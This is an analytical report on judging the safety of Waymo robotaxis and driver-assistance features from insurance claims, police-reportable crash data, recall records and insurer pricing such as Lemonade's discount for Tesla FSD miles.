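Liability claims miscount some harms partly because policies have limits. Until the end of 2024, a California driver could legally carry only $15,000 of cover per injured person. A company that runs driverless cars in the state has to show that it can pay $5 million. In the invented example below, three people suffer the same injury, and each has $80,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

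| Responsible party | Paid to the injured person | Legal costs | Insurer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with $15,000 of cover | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Driver with $100,000 of cover | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Robotaxi company that contests the claim and loses | $80,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

The robotaxi's claim costs more than nine times as much as the first driver's, although the harm is identical. Legal costs alone can greatly affect the cost of a claim. In Friedland's example from the first section, just under half of what the insurer spent went to the injured person's lost wages and medical bills.

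State law also distorts the average cost of an injury claim. In a no-fault state, people with minor injuries mostly claim on their own policies. The remaining liability claims tend to be for worse injuries, so the average cost is higher even if the roads are no more dangerous. If Waymo expanded in Florida, a no-fault state, its average injury claim could become more expensive without any change in its driving.

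Publicity can also affect the size of a settlement. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with her pinned under it. Cruise settled with her for roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), after a public outcry and accusations that the company had misled regulators about the crash. Her injuries were terrible, but if a motorist with minimum cover had caused them, the insurer might have paid $15,000.

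The Cruise crash also shows that a count of claims can poorly describe an event with two causes. A human driver started the crash, and the driverless car made it worse. A claims database might contain one claim against each, with no record of which did more harm.

It would be better to count claims by medical severity. Adjusters already see the bills and medical records, so they could record whether each person needed first aid, a hospital stay or long-term care. Researchers could then compare claims of similar severity. Waymo had only two injury claims, so it could describe both.

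### Failures that don't lead to claims

A driver can break the law, frighten people and put children at risk without facing a claim. Waymo's illegal passing of stopped school buses is the best-documented robotaxi example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights would set off again before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

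According to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The student could have been killed. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Without injury or damage, there is normally nothing to claim for.

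The federal investigation began in October 2025 after a media report of one incident. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that earlier incidents were likely. Much of the later evidence came from cameras on the school buses. By January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 violations, and Education Week reports that violations had continued after the recall.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents on January 12 and 14, one involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more violations.

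These incidents were much more frequent than claims. Jang's study of insurance pricing estimates that Waymo drove 7.3 million miles in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. If about half of those miles fell between the start of the school year and late January, the 23 violations come to roughly six per million miles. That is more than 15 times Waymo's rate of property-damage claims in the 2024 study. The true rate could be higher, because the district can count only violations that were recorded.

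Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the violations don't prove that Waymo is worse than people. To compare them, a researcher could use the bus cameras to count violations by Waymos and by other cars on the same routes, then divide each count by how often that kind of car met a stopped bus. That would give a human benchmark for a dangerous behavior long before enough children had been hurt to show a difference in claims.

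Other failures mainly harm the company. In May 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If an empty car drives into the water and its electronics fail, Waymo loses a car but nobody else has a claim. If a passenger is inside, the same mistake could drown them. A liability study would count the drowning but not the lost car, even though the lost car is a useful warning that someone could drown.

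Near misses with pedestrians also usually go unrecorded. NBC Bay Area has reported that school crossing guards said they had to dodge driverless cars. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine could do much more harm without touching anyone. To claim for that harm, the owner of a burning house would have to know that the robotaxi delayed the engine and then show that the delay made the damage worse.

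## Do other crash records agree with the claims?

Robotaxi companies must report crashes regardless of who caused them, so crash records include many of the harms that liability claims leave out. Like the insurance claims, these records show that Waymo's cars do much less harm per mile than human drivers. Estimates of the reduction range from 68% to 95%, mostly because researchers count different kinds of crash and calculate the human benchmark in different ways.

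### Police-reportable crashes

The best outside check on Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS. It compares crashes that companies reported under the SGO between July 2021 and December 2024 with human drivers' crashes in state police records.

The researchers began with 1,692 SGO records, which covered only 977 separate incidents, partly because two companies often had to report the same crash. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also removed two whose descriptions were too limited to judge, which left 736.

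Most of these crashes were very minor, so the researchers read each company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors and the publicity that a company's name on the door might attract. Crashes in which an airbag deployed always passed this test, while those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene usually didn't. The researchers answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted all 159 as police-reportable. Waymo was involved in 89 of them, and in 64 of those its car had no driver.

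Over about 50 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 on the same kinds of road, which excluded freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The table's ranges for each city assume that crashes follow a Poisson model.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo's million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | 95% range |
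|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

Austin's result is almost worthless because it rests on two crashes. One fewer would have made Waymo's rate about half the human rate.

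The overall human rate pools all four areas without weighting them by Waymo's mileage, even though Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

A bigger uncertainty is the researchers' judgment of what people would report. As a check, they searched the SGO data for any mention of police involvement and found it in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But by those percentages, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, which would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. The 59% figure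 probably understates the difference, because police may take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one.

Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 14 crashes and excludes seven in which the severity of any injury was unknown. Including such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the reduction to 75%.

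### Waymo's published crash rates

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering all 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The 95% figure means Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That reduction could still shrink slightly, because Waymo confirms severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains one.

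Kusano and colleagues describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and mileage in state records for the areas where Waymo operates, then adjusted those rates to match where in each city Waymo's cars drove. They also sorted crashes into eleven types.

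The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it wrongly looks twice as dangerous if an analyst divides human crashes by human miles. Nationally, the human rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

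For crashes with any injury, Waymo also corrects the human rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit the places where it operates, since the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. The results for airbags and serious injuries don't depend on the estimate, because Waymo doesn't correct those human rates.

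Waymo's largest percentage reductions are in single-vehicle crashes and in crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Its cars had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the 72 that human drivers would have had (97% fewer), and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 (96% fewer). The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 169 (48% fewer). Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

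### Why the reductions differ

The table puts the claims results next to the crash results.

| Record | Period | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims (Swiss Re and Waymo) | to July 2024 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% |
| Bodily-injury claims (Swiss Re and Waymo) | to July 2024 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 92% |
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 2021 to 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
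| Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag crashes (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious-injury crashes (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Fault probably explains most of the gap between 88% and 68%. A liability claim normally requires Waymo to be at least partly responsible, while the crash counts include every time someone else hit its car. Software can eliminate almost all of its own mistakes but can only partly protect the car from other people's. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

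The same study allows a rough test of this explanation. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Counting all ten gives 0.20 crashes per million miles. If human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, their rate would be 2.03, and Waymo's would be 90% lower. This is close to the 88% in the claims study, although the two studies use different records, different human benchmarks and different judges of responsibility.

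The two crash comparisons also handle reporting thresholds in opposite ways. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues removed Waymo's minor crashes because people wouldn't have reported similar ones. Waymo kept nearly every alleged injury in its own count and raised the human rate. Both of Waymo's rates are therefore about two and a half times as high as those in the IIHS study, yet the reductions are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but it is this close partly by luck, since slightly different assumptions would move either figure by several points.

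The difference in periods seems to matter less. More than four-fifths of Waymo's 271.3 million miles came after the IIHS study ended, but the reduction in injury crashes has changed little as mileage has grown. Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles, Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that it was 79% over 56.7 million, and it is now 82%. This makes it less likely that the claims results describe only an unusually good early period.

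### San Francisco: 35% or 90%?

These choices can greatly affect the results. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues reported that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reported 90% fewer injury crashes.

Much of this gap comes from comparing different outcomes. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo had 0.31 per million miles and human drivers had 1.28, a reduction of 76%. For crashes without a known injury, Waymo's rate was 12% higher than that of human drivers, at 1.25 per million miles against 1.12. The difference between these two results needs explaining.

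Local police practice is probably a large part of the answer. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) tells officers that they don't have to report most crashes that cause only property damage, but must document every crash involving an automated vehicle. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, also notes that most non-injury collisions produce no official report. If a human driver dents another car in San Francisco, the crash may therefore never appear in the police data, while the same dent caused by a Waymo can count as a police-reportable crash.

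The injury share of recorded human crashes also suggests that police around San Francisco left more non-injury crashes unrecorded. Injury crashes made up 53% of the total there, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. If police around San Francisco had recorded as many non-injury crashes for each injury crash as police in Los Angeles, the human rate would have been 2.9 and Waymo's reduction 47%. With Phoenix's ratio, the reduction would have been 64%. Neither city is a perfect guide. Arizona, for example, requires reports of damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000.

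A problem with the mileage data may also have affected the 35% figure. The official estimate of how much people drove around San Francisco rose 29% in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. If only the human crash rates from 2022 and 2023 are used, the reduction is 41%.

The remaining difference, between 76% and 90% fewer injury crashes, comes mainly from the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.28 in the IIHS study. Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the rate by 1.47, and adjusting for Waymo's busier streets multiplied it by 1.38 in the earlier study of location. That leaves a factor of about 2.6, probably mostly because the comparisons cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo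 wasn't operating during the study, while Waymo's benchmark comes from San Francisco's dense streets.

The city benchmark is better for this purpose because human crash rates vary so much within the region. The correction for unreported crashes is easier to dispute. Dropping only that correction gives an 85% reduction, which is a sensible cautious estimate for injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% figure is a poor measure of how well Waymo drives there, though it isn't wrong.

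### A comparison that needs no mileage

In November 2026, Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared the mix of crashes in SGO reports from all operators with the mix in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. This method doesn't require knowing how far anyone drove.

The clearest result comes from rear-end crashes, in which one vehicle strikes another. If drivers are hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times a group is struck can stand in for its mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure. Among human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1.000. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% range 0.05 to 0.23), or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. This covers only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment.

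Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS mileage data, Waymo's cars struck the other vehicle in two and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15. Needless hard braking could produce a low ratio without good driving, because a car that brakes too often gets hit more. If that were the explanation, Waymo's cars should have been struck more often per mile than human drivers, but they were struck an estimated 40% less often. Hard braking therefore can't explain why they so rarely run into anyone, though some of their braking may still be poor.

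Most of the driverless crashes in Jang's study were Waymo's. Leaving Waymo out gives a similar ratio of 0.143, but with a range of 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars probably hit vehicles in front less often than people do, but there isn't enough data to rank the companies.

Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the method. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. These are shares of crashes, not rates, so a fleet could have a small share of both types and still crash too often. However, they are consistent with the crash rates in Kusano and colleagues' paper, where intersection crashes fell the most and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

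The study also shows a problem with relying on company descriptions. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each description and judged which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model reached the same conclusion in only seven. Jang attributes this to how companies word their reports, and used the damage data for the main result. Teoh and colleagues relied on similar descriptions to decide who contributed to a crash. If they missed half of the crashes to which Waymo contributed, the true number would be 20, and the 90% reduction calculated above would fall to 80%.

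### Empty vehicles

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. An empty car can't have an injured occupant, so it tends to have fewer injury crashes even if it crashes just as often. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* measures how much this matters once a fairly serious crash has happened:

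| Vehicles in the crash | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human-driven | 65.6% |
| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless, occupied | 43.8% |
| Driverless, empty | 13.8% |

The share of crashes that injure someone differs by 37.5 percentage points between human-driven and driverless cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars reduces the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. This doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's overall safety advantage disappears, because the gap doesn't measure how often cars crash. Occupied cars may also drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones, which could explain part of the reduction.

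The IIHS data suggest how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate per mile. Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo, 15 involved an injury or were of unknown severity. If the same share applied to all 64 crashes, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 75% to 66%. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the stronger point, since empty seats can't explain the 82% reduction it shows.

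Empty vehicles should affect liability claims less than they affect counts of injury crashes. Property-damage claims hardly depend on who was in the car. The human benchmark for bodily injury already leaves out drivers' own injuries, so removing the driver gives Waymo no advantage there. Passengers are the only occupants who can affect the comparison, and many human drivers travel alone, so their cars often carry no potential claimant either.

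Suppose, as an extreme case, that both injury claims against Waymo came from its own passengers and that its cars were empty for half their miles. Filling every car would then double the claims to four, and the reduction would fall from 92% to 85%. The real effect of empty cars is probably much smaller.

Robotaxis also drive without passengers, so any rate per mile, including a claim rate, can understate the harm per trip. If a robotaxi drives two miles for each mile of human driving it replaces, the harm per trip is twice what it would be if it drove only the miles it replaced. Waymo's reductions would then be 77% for property-damage claims and 85% for injury claims. Private cars seldom drive such extra miles, but human taxi drivers also drive between fares, so the adjustment would be smaller if the robotaxi replaced a taxi. If it replaced a bus ride or a walk, it would not reduce human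 driving.

Waymo is wrong to argue that it could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before crashes increased. But any mile that doesn't replace human driving adds some risk, however little total traffic grows. A good study of the overall effect would measure what passengers would have done without the robotaxi.

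### Objections to the crash evidence

Critics also argue that the human average is too low a standard. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues partly agree, noting that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers and that beating it doesn't make a system safe. Waymo replies that cities can welcome automated vehicles and still invest in safer roads and enforce speed limits. The human average is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing human driving reduces harm, but not for deciding how much harm a company should be allowed to cause when it could prevent more.

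Another objection is that Waymo supplies the data used to judge its safety. IIHS did its own analysis, but the crash reports and driverless mileage in its study still come from Waymo. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found serious crashes missing from the reports that Waymo files with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). One was a six-car pileup on January 19, 2025, in which a man and his dog died. Another injured a cyclist the following month, and the cyclist's lawsuit alleges that two Waymos were involved.

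These omissions matter to anyone using the state's records, but they don't show that the published crash rates are wrong, because Waymo and Teoh and colleagues used federal SGO reports instead. California's form applies to companies testing automated vehicles. NHTSA checks the federal reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which makes it hard to hide a fatal crash but easier to leave out a minor injury. Insurance claims can help reveal missing injuries, because an injured person can file one without waiting for Waymo to report anything.

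Some studies find conditions in which automated vehicles perform badly. Jang describes work by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles generally did better, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent while turning. The turning result doesn't directly contradict Jang's and Waymo's seemingly conflicting figures for intersections, because Abdel-Aty and Ding included driver assistance and compared the odds of a crash within matched conditions. The dawn and dusk finding should be tested separately on driverless miles, which would require mileage by time of day.

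### Which companies publish their mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Teoh and colleagues report that other companies, including Zoox and Tesla, publish no mileage or only very limited figures. Zoox had ten possibly police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, some with a person supervising. Without its mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a good record. Cruise had 41 in driverless operation before it took its cars off the road in 2023, and the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for it either.

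California has been a partial exception, because companies have reported driverless miles to its Public Utilities Commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used those reports to estimate early crash rates for Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco.

No federal rule requires companies to publish mileage. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly miles for each location. It also asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash and an end to reports with the whole description blacked out. Virginia's transportation department also asked for mileage.

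NHTSA turned down the request in May. It argued that collecting mileage would change the purpose of the SGO and add to the reporting burden, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. The burden argument is weak for robotaxis, because their operators already log every mile. It is more reasonable for partial automation, where the cars belong to millions of private owners. A rule could require mileage only from driverless fleets.

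NHTSA plans to turn the SGO into a permanent regulation and expects to take public comments if it publishes a proposal, so the question may come up again soon. The agency has not committed to including mileage. For comparisons like these, the rule would need to require separate counts of driverless and supervised miles, and ideally of occupied and empty miles.

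## What do claims and premiums show about driver assistance?

Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and insurers have far more claims for them than for Waymo's robotaxis. Insurers can also compare cars that have a particular feature with similar cars that don't. These comparisons show that automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to, reduces claims. They show little further benefit from partial automation, although a small one could easily go undetected. Since January 2026, the insurer Lemonade has charged about half as much per mile when Tesla's partial automation is on. That price is weak evidence of safety, because Lemonade based it on Tesla's own data.

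### How HLDI isolates a feature

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) has studied safety features in this way for many car makes. One of its newest studies, *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years. A car's identification number doesn't show its optional features, so Mazda gave HLDI a list of the cars that had them. HLDI assumed the other Mazdas had none. If the list was incomplete, some equipped cars ended up in the comparison group, which would make the features look less effective than they are.

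HLDI then fitted a Poisson model of this form:

Expected claims = insured vehicle years × e^(a + b × feature + adjustments)

Here "feature" is 1 for cars with the feature and 0 for cars without it, and e^b − 1 is the change in claim frequency. For Mazda's basic emergency braking, b was −0.0265 for collision claims, which means 2.6% fewer claims. The adjustments cover the car's series and model year, the calendar year, the state, the number of vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age group, gender and marital status.

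HLDI can compare one Mazda CX-5 with another from the same year, insured for a driver of similar age in the same state. A robotaxi study can't match cars and drivers this closely, because ordinary motorists don't drive Waymo's cars without the software. Swiss Re's latest-generation benchmark matched Waymo with human drivers only by the approximate age of their cars. Both drivers in HLDI's comparison also have ordinary insurance, so an injured person has much the same reasons to claim against either. HLDI's comparison therefore avoids the problems that Waymo's recordings and wealth create for robotaxi studies.

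The model can adjust only for what insurers record. Mazdas with a heads-up display, which projects the car's speed onto the windshield, had 3% fewer collision claims and 9% fewer bodily-injury claims. HLDI suggests drivers with the display look away from the road less. But people who pay for better-equipped cars may also drive more carefully, and the study can't separate these explanations. HLDI also measures exposure in vehicle years, so a feature whose buyers drive more than other people will look worse than it is.

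### Fewer claims with emergency braking

The table compares Mazdas that had each set of features with Mazdas that had none of them. Each row adds to the features in the row above.

| Features | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and forward collision warning | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Plus adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and high-beam assist | 16% fewer | 18% fewer |
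| Plus lane departure prevention | 19% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Plus emergency braking that detects pedestrians | 30% fewer | Fewer, but could be chance |
| Plus an alert for tired or distracted drivers | 23% fewer | More, but could be chance |
| Plus emergency braking in reverse | 39% fewer | 21% fewer, but could be chance |

Claims generally fell further as Mazda added features, as expected if the features work. But Mazda was also improving its older features, so the added ones don't explain the whole drop. Pedestrian detection became standard in the 2019 model year, which left HLDI few newer cars without it to compare. The injury results in the last three rows are therefore very uncertain.

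According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), emergency braking in reverse prevents many of the low-speed parking lot collisions that account for most claims. The 39% reduction therefore doesn't mean that serious crashes fell by 39%.

Other HLDI data make the property-damage results plausible. *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a 2025 presentation by HLDI's Matt Moore, reports that front-to-rear crashes account for 41% of repair estimates and that emergency braking halves such crashes. Halving them would cut damage claims by about 20%, which is between the 13% for Mazda's early system and the 30% for the later one.

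Cars with driver assistance features are safer, but their average claim often costs more. Moore's *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (2026) describes a comparison of otherwise identical cars from model years 2017 to 2022. Cars with a bundle of these features had almost 40% fewer property-damage claims, but each claim cost about 15% more on average. The cars' own expensive sensors can't explain that increase, because property-damage cover pays for the other car. Moore attributes it to the features preventing mostly cheap, low-speed crashes, which leaves a larger share of expensive claims. Total property-damage costs were still almost 30% lower. Robotaxi claims could follow the same pattern, so a rising average cost per claim would not by itself show that the software was getting worse.

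### Little added benefit from partial automation

The main claims studies of partial automation are several years old. HLDI compared BMWs and Nissans with three sets of features. The first set included emergency braking, the second added adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the third added lane centering. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering together make up partial automation. The table shows the change in property-damage claims for each set compared with cars that had none of these features, as IIHS (2024) reported.

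| Cars | Emergency braking | Plus adaptive cruise control | Plus lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | 8% fewer | No further benefit | No further benefit |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | 13% fewer | 25% fewer | No significant further benefit |

Even the extra reduction from BMW's cruise control is doubtful. According to Moore's presentation, BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

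The claims data alone are too weak to support the firm conclusion of David Harkey, the president of IIHS, that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". They don't show whether the system was on during a crash or what kind of road the car was on. Many systems are meant mainly for highways, where crashes are relatively rare, so claims from parking lots and city streets can hide any benefit.

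A driver assistance system can prevent many of the crashes it is designed for and still have little effect on overall claims and premiums. Moore estimates that a system limited to interstates could address 6% of crashes. If drivers used the system for half of their interstate driving, and it prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise happen during that use, total crashes would fall by only about 1.5%, by a rough calculation.

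HLDI's first BMW study had about 120,000 insured vehicle years for cars with partial automation and 30,000 for cars with the package just below it, according to IIHS's *Benefits From Advanced Driver Assistance Systems are Growing* (2020). At 3 property-damage claims per 100 vehicle years, as in the invented town from the first section, the groups would have about 3,600 and 900 claims. Chance alone could move the difference between them by about 7% in either direction, far more than the 1.5% effect HLDI would be looking for. The first Nissan study was smaller, with fewer than 9,000 vehicle years for partial automation. HLDI updated both studies in 2021, but a 1.5% effect would still be very hard to detect.

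Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore turned to police reports from 17 states, which let her select the types of crash and road where partial automation should help most. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Partial automation may not explain that difference, because Cicchino found that it was just as large on slow roads, where Nissan's system does little. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle.

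Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and on highways these cars had 43% fewer lane departure crashes in poor light but only 13% fewer in daylight, according to Moore's figures. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes on either kind of road.

Cicchino's study is better evidence than the claims because it covers the situations where a benefit should appear. But its data don't show whether the system was on, and the cars were five to eleven years old by 2024. The results give little reason to think those early systems prevented crashes, but they are much weaker evidence about current ones. Moore's June 2025 presentation still used the 2021 claims analyses for BMW and Nissan, and its results for Cadillac's Super Cruise used data only through 2021. The newer Mazda study doesn't test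 lane centering.

### Was the system on?

Not knowing whether a feature was on matters much less for emergency braking, because most drivers never turn it off. Moore's presentation reports that researchers who checked cars at dealerships found front crash prevention on in an average of 93% of them. But drivers have to switch partial automation on each time, and most use it only occasionally. HLDI's studies therefore measure the effect on claims of having partial automation in the car, which may be very different from the effect while the system is driving.

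In 2018, HLDI found that Autopilot, Tesla's earlier partial automation, came with fewer collision claims but otherwise added little to the benefits of the Model S's other safety features, according to IIHS. Moore said a better answer would require knowing how many Teslas had Autopilot and how often drivers used it (Electrek, 2018).

Some insurers can now get that information from the car. Lemonade connects to a customer's Tesla, with permission, and counts the miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) separately from the rest. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation, because a person must supervise it.

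### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade launched its FSD policy in Arizona on January 26, 2026. It charges about 50% less for each mile driven with FSD and its normal price for manual miles. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president, said that Teslas driven with FSD "are involved in far fewer accidents", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026).

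Lemonade bases its explanation of the price on Tesla's figures, not its own claims data. According to Tesla, FSD reduces crashes by 52% overall, 14% on highways and 63% on other roads. Lemonade sums this up as FSD miles being twice as safe as manual ones. Elsewhere, Tesla has said that FSD has seven times fewer collisions, a much larger reduction of about 86%, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla insurance gets 50% cheaper when FSD is driving*. Tesla's safety report compares FSD with the US average, which includes many older cars with fewer safety features, so Lemonade was right to use a more modest figure.

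Lemonade doesn't seem to have published any claims results for FSD since then. In its investor updates up to November 17, 2026, it reported that the policy is available in six states and that its car insurance business has grown 63% in a year, but it gave no claim rate for FSD miles. The loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) in earlier updates cover either all of its car policies or the whole company.

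Lemonade's discount therefore adds little to Tesla's own evidence that FSD is safe. Treating the two as separate evidence would count the same data twice.

### Drivers choose when to use it

Even perfect records of when FSD was on wouldn't settle how safe it is, because drivers choose when to use it. In an invented example, drivers have 1 claim per million miles on highways and 4 on streets, whether the software is on or off. They use the software mostly on highways:

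| | Share of miles on highways | Share of miles on streets | Claims per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on | 80% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Software off | 20% | 80% | 3.4 |

The software appears to reduce claims by 53%, even though it has no effect. This is almost exactly the overall reduction Tesla reports.

Tesla reports separate reductions for highways and other roads, which partly accounts for drivers choosing where to use FSD. But streets vary much more than highways do. A driver might use FSD on a wide suburban road, then take over in a crowded parking lot or heavy rain. Much of the 63% reduction on non-highway roads could therefore come from drivers using FSD in easier conditions. The 14% reduction on highways may be closer to the software's effect there, although drivers can also choose easier times to use it on highways.

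How an analyst classifies a crash that follows a takeover also matters. If FSD steers toward a parked car and the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, the miles leading up to the crash were FSD miles, but the driver was in control at impact. Counting that as a manual crash would make the software look safer than it is. The SGO's 30-second rule avoids this problem in the federal crash reports. An insurer that uses FSD miles to set prices should publish its own rule for classifying these crashes.

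A discount for miles driven with the software on can make sense even if the software doesn't prevent any claims. In the example, those miles produce about half as many claims as manual miles, so charging half as much for them is reasonable. But the insurer must then charge more for manual miles, because they are riskier than average. If a customer drives half of their miles in each mode, their overall rate is 2.5 claims per million miles. An insurer that charges this average rate for manual miles and half of it for the others would collect enough to cover only 1.875 claims per million miles, a shortfall of 25%.

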